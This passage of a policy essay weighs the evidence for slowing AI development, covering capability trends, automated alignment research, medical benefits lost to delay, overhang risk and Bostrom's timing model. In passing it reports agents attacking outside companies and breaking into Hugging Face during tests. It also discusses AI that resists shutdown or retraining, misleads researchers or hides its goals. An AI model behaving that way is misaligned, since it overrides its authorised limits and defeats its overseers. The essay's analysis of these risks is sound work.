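Grace also argues, without relying on precedent, that developers have no economic reason to build an AI system that would probably destroy them, because it would be worth nothing to them. But this would stop them only if they believed the danger was real. Kalra and colleagues expect that some scientists might make mirror life because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk, and AI developers could reason the same way. AI also has no clear gap between useful and dangerous work like the one between mirror molecules and mirror bacteria. Each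 new model is a product people want, and developers may not know whether it is dangerous until they have trained it.

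## What would more time before stronger AI be used for?

As with a new drug, delaying an AI model is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the risk. The case for slowing AI therefore depends on what people would do with the extra time. At its strongest, it runs like this:

1. AI systems are speeding up the research that makes AI more capable.
2. Developers' understanding of their models, and their safeguards, are not improving as quickly.
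3. More capable AI could fail in ways that nobody could reverse.
4. With more time, researchers could make such failures much less likely.

So developers should hold back capability until safety catches up.

Whether researchers can use extra time to make AI safer matters as much as how fast AI is improving, because if they can't, a slowdown does little except postpone AI's benefits. Most of the public dispute is about the speed of improvement, though, and there is less evidence on whether extra time would make AI safer.

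### How fast is AI improving?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this "time horizon" is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. That is a tenfold increase each year. The best public models now reach 27 hours, or a little over three working days. If the trend continued, a year's delay would mean having AI that can do three days' work instead of AI that can do nearly seven weeks' work.

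The trend looks fairly solid. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some of the times come from very few attempts and others are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. One kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current rate that is only about four months of progress.

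It is less clear that the tests resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, AI's performance on real work would lag the chart by about a year and a half, and Naam says the gap is growing. So the seven weeks above should not be taken literally.

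According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also found that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

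Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Part of AI progress comes from adding compute, so for overall progress to double, researchers must find better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Taking this into account, Cotra very roughly estimates that AI has multiplied researchers' labour by ten, while Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at twelve.

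Many who want to slow AI worry more about this feedback than about today's pace. Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, said most signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

### Why safety might fall behind

Faster research would be much less worrying if safety research sped up just as much. It may not, partly because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, such as whether code runs or a proof is valid. A computer cannot easily check whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well when it had a real chance to do harm.

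Some safety work also takes a fixed amount of calendar time. If outside auditors need three months to examine a model and companies start producing a new one every two months, the auditors will fall behind however good they are. METR has had a mild version of this problem. The economist Samuel Hammond pointed out in the summer that METR could not measure how long models could work alone once that time exceeded about 13 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, but models now reach 27 hours, only about one doubling past the old limit.

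In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies during a test, and OpenAI discovered only afterwards that there had been a gap in its supervision for months. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He does not show how he arrived at those numbers, but he is right that if capability rises and alignment stays the same, the same kind of failure does more harm.

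Even a disaster on that scale might be repairable. The argument for waiting is much stronger if AI poses an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People usually make technologies safer by fixing them after they fail. When Cutter's polio vaccine paralysed children, the government suspended vaccination, tightened the rules and started again. Developers would not get that second chance with an AI system that could prevent them from shutting it down or retraining it.

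Nobody knows how likely this is. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at around 40%, though he calls his numbers very approximate. Many people would put it far lower. But even a 1% chance of human extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, so a considerable delay would be worth it, but only if it reduced that chance at least slightly.

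### What Amodei would do with the time

When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and had little ability to deceive or hack. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

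Models can now do all of these things, sometimes when nobody wants them to, so researchers can study the failures directly. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Thomas has a more specific list. He wants much better interpretability, which means working out what is happening inside a model from its internal numbers. He also wants experienced independent auditors, thorough investigations of incidents, stronger ways to control models that may be misaligned, and better defences against engineered diseases. Training auditors and investigating incidents are the most convincing items, because they mostly take time and people, so it is easy to see how another year would help.

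They also weaken Amodei's argument about 2023. Auditors could have started practising on GPT-4, and governments could have used a pause to build expertise. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* offers a partial answer, arguing that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks because nobody yet knew what form they would take. That is a reasonable point about detailed safety rules, but it is less convincing about expertise, which would have been useful whatever the risks turned out to be.

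If superintelligent AI differs from the models of 2026 as much as those models differ from GPT-4, a year spent studying current models may teach researchers little about the systems they fear most.

### Would a year or two be enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think it would be nowhere near enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers do not choose an AI's goals the way a programmer writes instructions. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Researchers can only test the model safely while it is too weak to overpower people. If they misjudge how it will behave once it is strong enough to do so, they will not get to try again.

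On this view, good results from today's models are weak evidence about superintelligence, and another year of such results would add little. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long.

The AI Futures Project is less pessimistic but still wants far more time than Amodei does. Lifland writes that getting the risk very low would take many years. He doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous".

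Some of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept. Suppose two years of work cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. Amodei could fairly say that the time had greatly reduced the risk, while Lifland could fairly say that 5% was still intolerable. But they also disagree about what is achievable. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that with the right choices people could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that it amounts to believing competent management and moderate caution will be enough.

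It is hard to see how anyone could settle this in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no test on a weak model can show that a strong one is safe. But if abilities arrive gradually, researchers will see milder versions of many failures first, as they did in July, and should learn something from them. That seems a good reason to expect a year or two of work to help, but not to be confident that it would be enough. Several research groups have tried to quantify how fast safety improves, but their estimates depend heavily on assumptions about this same question.

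### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI could speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up the rest of AI research, safety might keep pace without a slowdown. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that worked on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent took one failure, read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and checked its score on public safety tests, then tried to improve on it.

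The agents' best methods substantially reduced all ten failures without much loss of general ability. They also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, developed worse methods. Starting the agents with the humans' ideas did not help. These results show that the agents can do useful alignment work quickly and without much guidance. They do not show that the agents are better researchers, because eight hours is very little time for a research project.

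Chen and colleagues chose these failures because good tests for them already existed. Many of the hardest problems have no such test. One example is getting a model to reveal what it knows when its developers can't find out any other way. An agent working on such a problem could make a mistake, or deliberately mislead people, without anyone noticing.

AI also seems to be poor at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare AI-written proposals for safety research, and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident. They estimate that another human expert would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better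 than guessing.

It would be strange for a model with better judgement than the experts to make judgements that look so close to random, though the experts could be wrong and such a model would sometimes disagree with them.

Models do much better at designing experiments to make AI more capable. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems and measured how much computation they needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, and it cost roughly a thirtieth as much as an average human attempt. The plausible range for the efficiency estimate is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

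Sherburn's problems were fixed in advance and had scores, while Baig and colleagues asked which problems were worth working on, so it would be too simple to conclude that AI is good at capabilities research and bad at safety research. Outside safety, AI also has trouble judging which work is worthwhile. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

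Understanding why scores rise matters more for safety than for product development. A company can make a better product by raising scores, even if nobody understands why they went up. Higher safety scores are less reassuring, because a model could pass every test and still be dangerous in a situation nobody tested. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that success in alignment research is extremely hard to measure. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) similarly distinguishes running alignment experiments, which suits current AI well, from working out what alignment should mean and how to measure it, which takes more judgement.

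If human judgement is what limits safety research, extra months are valuable, because people can't do ten months of careful thinking in one. This is probably the best evidence for slowing down, but it could quickly become out of date if the next models have much better judgement.

### Does safety work need the stronger models?

Opponents of a slowdown can use Amodei's argument about 2023 against him. If researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the models of 2023, perhaps they need the models of 2028 to learn what matters about superintelligence. Researchers may also need those later models as assistants. And Amodei himself expects AI to be among the best defenses against other AI that is carelessly built or misused. A pause would deprive safety researchers of these stronger models.

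This is a good objection to a long halt in all training, at least for someone who thinks stronger models would be safe to use. It is much weaker against pacing, because researchers would still get stronger models and would have more time to study each one. A company could also use a new model for safety research before using it to build the next one. Anthropic's promised 14-day wait allows this, since it rules out only research aimed at making future models more capable. Two weeks is very short for serious research, but a longer wait could follow the same rule.

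The poor result on judging proposals also weakens the objection somewhat. Unless the next models are much better at deciding what safety research to do, getting them sooner may not help much with the hardest part. Researchers also still have much to learn from the models they already have.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the objection for a different reason. An AI capable of solving alignment for superintelligence might already be dangerous, and developers who couldn't check its solution themselves would need to know that the AI was aligned before relying on it to align others. Developers may be able to avoid this circularity by using weaker, better-understood models to check stronger ones, but each step again takes time.

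### Time for laws, jobs and defenders

Even if companies solved alignment tomorrow, other people would still need time to adapt. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that models could hardly program four years earlier but now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law. Amodei thought even the early steps governments were taking were at least a year behind.

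Hammond argues that human developers used to need months to produce each model, which gave others time to discover what the last one could do and strengthen their systems against it. If AI takes over most of the research, that interval could shrink to almost nothing, and he wants companies and governments to restore it deliberately. Suppose, for example, that a new model can find a flaw in hospital software, and hospitals need three months to install the repair. If attackers get a similar model after one month, the hospitals are exposed for two months, but if attackers get it after four, the repair is already installed.

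More time might also help workers adjust to losing their jobs. Workers can often retrain or retire if their occupation disappears over fifteen years, but they may not manage either if it disappears in two. But Amodei's proposals for slowing job losses, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, do not require slower AI research. They would slow the replacement of workers while still letting scientists use the newest models to look for medicines.

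## What would be lost by slowing AI?

Slowing AI delays whatever good it would have done, and a later cure may be no use to people who are already ill. This loss counts against any slowdown, as does technology's long record of making life better. Opponents also argue that people learn about AI's risks by using it, that a pause could end in a sudden jump, and that limits would give too much power to whoever sets them. These three objections depend much more on how the slowdown is designed.

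### Lives and living standards

Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, made one of the boldest claims about AI and medicine when he wrote in September that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". He gave his reasons in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024). A few discoveries, such as CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and he thought very large numbers of highly capable AI systems could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biology and medicine might then make 50 to 100 years of progress in a decade or less.

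If he is right, delay would lead to a great many deaths. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. Suppose AI would eventually lead to treatments that prevented a third of all deaths. If a one-year slowdown made all the treatments a year late, about 20 million people would die who could have lived longer. That matches the highest estimate of lives saved by Covid-19 vaccines in their first year. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called letting people die this way a form of murder.

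Slowing AI would also hurt living standards. In an August 2025 interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, John Collison of the payments company Stripe asked whether the big risk was that slower progress would deprive people of welfare. He mentioned Amodei's suggestion that AI could produce economic growth of 10% a year. If a rise in growth from 2% to 10% came a year late, incomes would be about 7% lower in every later year than without the delay, for as long as the fast growth lasted.

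But anyone who uses these figures against a slowdown has to accept the forecast behind them. AI that could do a century of medical research in a decade would also be powerful enough to do enormous harm. Mowshowitz notes that some opponents of a pause think AI has too much potential to delay, while others think it has too little to need delaying. Either view makes sense alone, but anyone who combines the huge benefits of the first with the small risks of the second needs a separate argument that extremely powerful AI would be safe.

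The loss also depends on what would have happened without a slowdown. Ball said that most signers of the July letter would accept progress much faster than today's. If so, cures might still come sooner under the slowdown they want than many opponents of slowing expect.

Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build it, so building it is not a gamble with fixed odds. This is a fair reply to Andreessen, who counts the deaths from delay but not the deaths that delay might prevent. It does not reduce the number of deaths from delay, however, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how long a delay would be worth that loss of life.

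### What AI has done for medicine

By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. After 16 weeks in two large trials, 69–71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11–13% on placebo. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027. But it is debatable whether zasocitinib is an AI drug. Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics simulations, and the company's head of research has distanced himself from the label.

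Generative AI suggested both rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and the protein it blocks. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026), the drug's developer, announced in September that it had given the first patient a dose in a final-stage trial. About 320 people will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results should arrive in October 2029. A stronger AI model in 2027 would not shorten that year of treatment.

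AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in the first phase of testing, but Bilodeau (2026) warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the advantage might not last into later phases. One candidate for the nerve disease ALS has already failed in an early trial.

Stronger models could still save lives by choosing better drugs. According to FDA figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25–30% of those pass phase 3, so around 6% pass all three. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2, the same number of early trials would produce twice as many successful drugs, provided companies paid for the extra phase 3 trials.

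Better drugs might also need shorter trials. Amodei argued in 2024 that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting their benefit takes a lot of evidence. A trial of a drug with twice the effect needs roughly a quarter as many patients. He cited the Covid-19 vaccines as an example of how fast an effective product can get through trials, although those trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching the virus.

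Without a slowdown, diagnosis could improve sooner. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Real patients are harder to question than simulated ones, and a generalist would normally send the hardest cases to a specialist, but the gap is still large. The system already exists, so patients now need hospitals to test it and start using it, which a limit on new frontier models would not prevent.

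### Stronger models or wider use?

Across science as a whole, it is harder to separate what needs stronger models from what needs wider use of existing ones. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Some work had become faster, and the delay had moved to experiments and checking.

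Slowing frontier AI delays science less when laboratories have a backlog of hypotheses to test. If a laboratory already has more than it can test, getting another hundred six months later will not delay its next experiment. Smarter models might help it pick the best hypothesis to test first, so slowing AI could still delay some discoveries.

*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* shows that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them 100 times as fast saves less than 5% of the total time. The essay also describes a start-up called Capable, which says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The company had to build the other five, which include rapid synthesis, quality control and animal testing, to keep up with the designs.

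Anthropic has tried to model the difference between wider use and stronger models in *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which Radar Digital (2026) summarised:

| Field | Current AI, widely used | AI that does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and statistics | About 2 times today's output | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3–4 times |

By these estimates, wider use of current models would bring a large gain, but most of the possible gain would require stronger models, even in chemistry. Laboratory scientists spend about 40% of their time on physical work, which limits how much any model can help them. Mathematicians usually don't have to wait for experiments, and AI systems are already proving open conjectures.

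The figures are hypothetical and come from a company that sells AI. They also leave out the quality of the hypotheses and some equipment costs. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a randomised trial. Researchers gave 400 social scientists two months of access to Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs programs. Over six months, these scientists started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so this may change.

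Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* attributes many delays in drug development to policy and operations rather than a lack of scientific capability. When Anthropic published it, the company's most capable model was refusing life-science tasks, though a programme to give scientists access was planned. Such a block may well prevent misuse, but a month of it probably sets medicine back more than a month's delay to a model that hasn't been trained yet. Delaying new models would matter more over several years, because laboratories and hospitals would have time to adapt and weak models would hold them back more.

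### Learning by using AI

People often find out what is wrong with a technology by using it. Doctors had vaccinated millions of people before they discovered that mRNA vaccines occasionally cause heart inflammation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both major technologies.

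"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt and adapt to those products. The last two can take decades even when models improve quickly. They argue that many dangers can't be found or fixed inside the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter may catch the fraud. They therefore want governments to gather evidence about risks and build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think drastic measures designed to control superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

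This is a good argument against keeping models out of use. It is weaker against slowing frontier development, because people could go on learning from existing models, though they would lose what they could have learned from models that hadn't been built. The argument also assumes that society can recover from the mistakes it learns from, which people worried about existential risk deny.

Recent evidence on the thesis is mixed. In Anthropic's survey of quantitative social scientists, regular use of coding agents rose very quickly, from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. But the trial found no increase in papers, as one would expect if people need years to reorganise their work around a new tool.

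*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay criticizing Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, argues that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. Yet it also opposes slowing down, at least for defensive capabilities, because adversaries will keep improving their means of attack. So someone can reject the forecast and still share Narayanan and Kapoor's dislike of broad limits.

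### A jump when the pause ends

While training is paused, chip factories keep running, builders finish data centres and researchers think of better methods, all of which make later training more effective. When the pause ends, developers can use these improvements all at once. People in the field call this accumulated potential an overhang.

The concern is realistic. Hammond wrote in the summer that recent advances had come mostly from longer training on old computing clusters, while companies had far larger ones under construction or about to come online. A pause that began then could have ended with those clusters ready to use.

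Suppose the compute available for training quadruples every year and a company trains a new model each quarter. Without a pause, each model uses about 1.4 times as much compute as the one before. If the company pauses for a year, its next model uses four times as much as its last one. That model is no stronger than the one the company would have had by then anyway, but researchers lose the models in between, where they might have seen milder versions of a dangerous failure.

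Developers probably wouldn't catch up completely after a pause. Finding better methods takes experiments, so a pause that covered large experiments would slow the search. Investors would also buy fewer chips if they expected a long pause. A short pause would hardly affect construction, because data centres take so long to plan and build, but it would also leave less to catch up on.

The year of waiting would still be valuable if people used it well, for example to train auditors or repair software before facing the stronger model. The objection is an argument against a pause that ends all at once. Governments could instead raise the permitted level in steps, with time to test each new model, or limit the growth of compute as well as its use. Pacing development this way also leaves some compute unused, but developers would still build the intermediate models.

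### Who gets the power?

Slowing AI would require someone to decide how fast is too fast. Mowshowitz, who supports preparing for a slowdown, accepts that this means giving some group of people a way to steer AI's development, and that there are reasons to worry about it. Hammond, for example, has proposed an industry consortium with a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which could enforce coordinated delays. This would look to a sceptic much like a cartel, with the leading companies agreeing, with official approval, not to compete too hard. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

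How much a limit entrenches the leading companies depends on its form. If every developer needed a licence that cost $50 million in tests and lawyers, Anthropic would barely notice the expense, but a start-up with $100 million might give up. A cap on capability would stop the leaders first and let smaller companies catch up, though nobody could overtake the leaders by exceeding the cap. If the cap applied only in democracies, Chinese companies could also catch up, or exceed it.

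Limits can also outlast their reasons. The strep A vaccine ban lasted about 30 years, and the 2025 suspension of risky virus research ran far past its deadline. By contrast, NIH relaxed its gene-splicing rules within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. An expiry date would force supporters of an AI limit to justify it again, but the limit might lapse during a political deadlock while the danger remained.

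But going as fast as possible could concentrate power even more. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its closest rival. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, the leader's models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. If AI took over the research and the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would let them handle tasks eight times as long. Hammond includes runaway concentration of power among the dangers of leaving such a process alone. Opponents of central control therefore have a reason to want some limit on speed, but also good reason to insist that it be narrow, with an expiry date and a cap rather than a licence.

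### The record of technological progress

For most of history, about half of all children died before adulthood, compared with fewer than one in twenty now. Much of this decline is due to technology, and people at the time often feared the technologies involved. Accelerationists, who want faster technological progress, conclude that anyone who wants to hold a technology back should have to meet a very high standard of proof.

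Andreessen's manifesto is the best-known statement of this position. In it, he names the precautionary principle as an enemy and blames it for holding back nuclear power, a mistake he considers perhaps the most catastrophic in Western society during his lifetime. The evidence on coal deaths suggests he is right that it was a very harmful mistake, and the drug lag also suggests that precaution can do harm.

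This presumption defeats some of the usual arguments for slowing AI, such as that it will destroy jobs, spread falsehoods and copy other people's work. Similar arguments would have applied to power looms and the printing press, and few people now wish anyone had stopped those. If disruption to existing arrangements were the only reason to slow AI, the record of past technologies would be a strong reason not to.

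The record of past technologies is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Suppose people have introduced 100 technologies as important as electricity, and none has destroyed civilisation. If AI were just another such technology, we could be 95% confident only that its chance of doing so was below about 3%. A 3% chance of killing everyone would still mean about 240 million expected deaths. The record may not justify even that much confidence, because if an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to observe it.

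The history of progress also shows mainly that new technologies are good to have, and much less about how quickly each should arrive. Parents in 1950 had good reason to want a polio vaccine as soon as possible, but they would still have been right to accept a few more weeks of testing in April 1955.

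## What do mathematical models say about how long to wait?

Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of how long people should wait before creating superintelligence and how much risk they should accept. Their answers range from no wait to millions of years. Some of that range comes from different guesses about AI, but a lot of it comes from differences in what each author values.

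The biggest choice is whose lives to count. On a person-affecting view, an action is good or bad because of what it does to people who already exist. On an impersonal view, all the value it leads to counts, including the lives of people not yet conceived. Extinction is terrible on either view, but on a person-affecting view it is about as bad as eight billion early deaths, and those people will die anyway unless someone finds a way to stop ageing.

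### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows from the person-affecting view. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease than like Russian roulette, to which people often compare it.

He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, so people will live about 1,400 more years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the chance of the bad outcome is x, launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. That is more than 40 as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

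The general rule uses m₀ for the yearly chance of dying before a launch and m₁ for the chance after a successful one. At a constant death rate, average remaining life is 1 divided by that rate. If q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after, launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ and never launching is worth q₀/m₀. So launching is better if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Suppose superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40. The highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also became twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be 67%.

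Few people would accept a 96% chance of death for a 4% chance of living another 1,400 years, even though the average, 56 years, is more than the 40 they could otherwise expect. Bostrom concedes that most people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He accounts for this by valuing each extra year slightly less than the one before, at a rate taken from studies of health choices. This lowers the highest acceptable risk of death only from 97% to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

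### How long to wait for more safety

A society can also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Suppose the risk today is P. If everyone waits a year, one person in 40 dies in the meantime, and each of them loses a (1 − P) chance of 1,400 years. In return, everyone else's chance of those 1,400 years rises by the amount that P has fallen, and people get to live through the year itself before taking the gamble. Dividing all of this by 1,400 gives the condition for waiting another year:

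yearly fall in P > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

At a risk of 20%, the right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points. Waiting is better if a year of work would cut the risk from 20% to 17%, but launching is better if the work would cut it only to 19%.

Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. If r is the continuous rate of that decline (minus the natural logarithm of 1 minus the yearly fraction), the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). His formula gives these waits:

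| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 2% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 19.7 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk favour an early launch. In the table's 20% row, if the risk falls by a fiftieth each year, a year of waiting removes only 0.4 percentage points, far too little to make up for the deaths that occur in that year. If it falls by nine tenths a year, it reaches 1% within 16 months, and waiting longer has little benefit. Waits are long when the risk is high and progress is slow but not negligible. The longest wait in the table ends with a launch that still has a 54% chance of killing everyone.

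However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that gives an average remaining life of 40 years. But most people's deaths are decades away. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to just under 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, if the risk is 20%, the yearly risk reduction needed to justify waiting drops from 1.9 percentage points to about 0.5. Safety work that removed a twentieth of the risk (one point) each year would then justify waiting, though it would not at the 2.5% rate.

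The average also hides a conflict between people's interests. Someone with five years to live should refuse to wait unless the risk is falling by about 16 percentage points a year. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that a successful launch would bring, so they lose almost nothing by waiting another year. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. He concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch.

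### Valuing later years less

Economists often apply a discount rate, which makes a benefit count for less the later it comes. These formulas add the rate to both death rates. A 3% rate cuts the go-or-never threshold from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they barely count. At a 20% risk, it also reduces the drop in risk needed to justify waiting from 1.9 percentage points to 1.3.

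Bostrom finds that discounting rarely leads to very long delays, but it can. For the same AI, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 2% a year, the best choice under his formula is to launch immediately if there is no discounting and to wait about 22 years at a 3% discount rate.

Discounting can also favour speed. If life would be much better after a launch, an impatient person wants the better life sooner. At a 20% risk, discounting switches from favouring delay to favouring speed once a year of life after the launch is worth more than 1.25 years of life now.

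### A short pause near the end

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work. He imagines very fast gains for weeks or months, fast gains for about a year, and then slower ones as the easy problems run out.

Suppose the risk is 20% and research on weaker models removes a twentieth of it each year. That is one percentage point, less than the 1.9 needed to justify a year's wait, so there is no reason to hold back yet. Once the system exists, researchers could halve the risk in a year. That removes ten points, so a pause is well worth it. If progress then drops back to a twentieth a year, another year removes only half a point, and launching is better than waiting. He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".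 In many of the cases he tried, the best pause lasted months or a few years. In some, it was even worth hurrying through the earlier stage to reach the one where research reduces the risk faster.

Tests can make the pause more useful. In one version of the model, the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%, so the expected risk is 50%. The chance of failing a test equals the true risk. Passing one test lowers the expected risk to about 20%, because very dangerous systems seldom pass. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date. But this relies on dangerous systems failing tests, which they may not do.

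The advice also assumes that people can safely keep a finished system in the laboratory while they study it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a developer that raced to build a far more capable system might never reach the careful final pause. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections to the person-affecting model

Critics say the model leaves out most of what living people care about. Parents want their children to outlive them, and many people would hate for humanity to end even if they had a long life first. Bostrom thinks family ties roughly cancel out, because old people may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents'. On the concern for humanity as a whole, he has replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but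 thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. He also thinks governments in practice care even less about future generations than about the present one.

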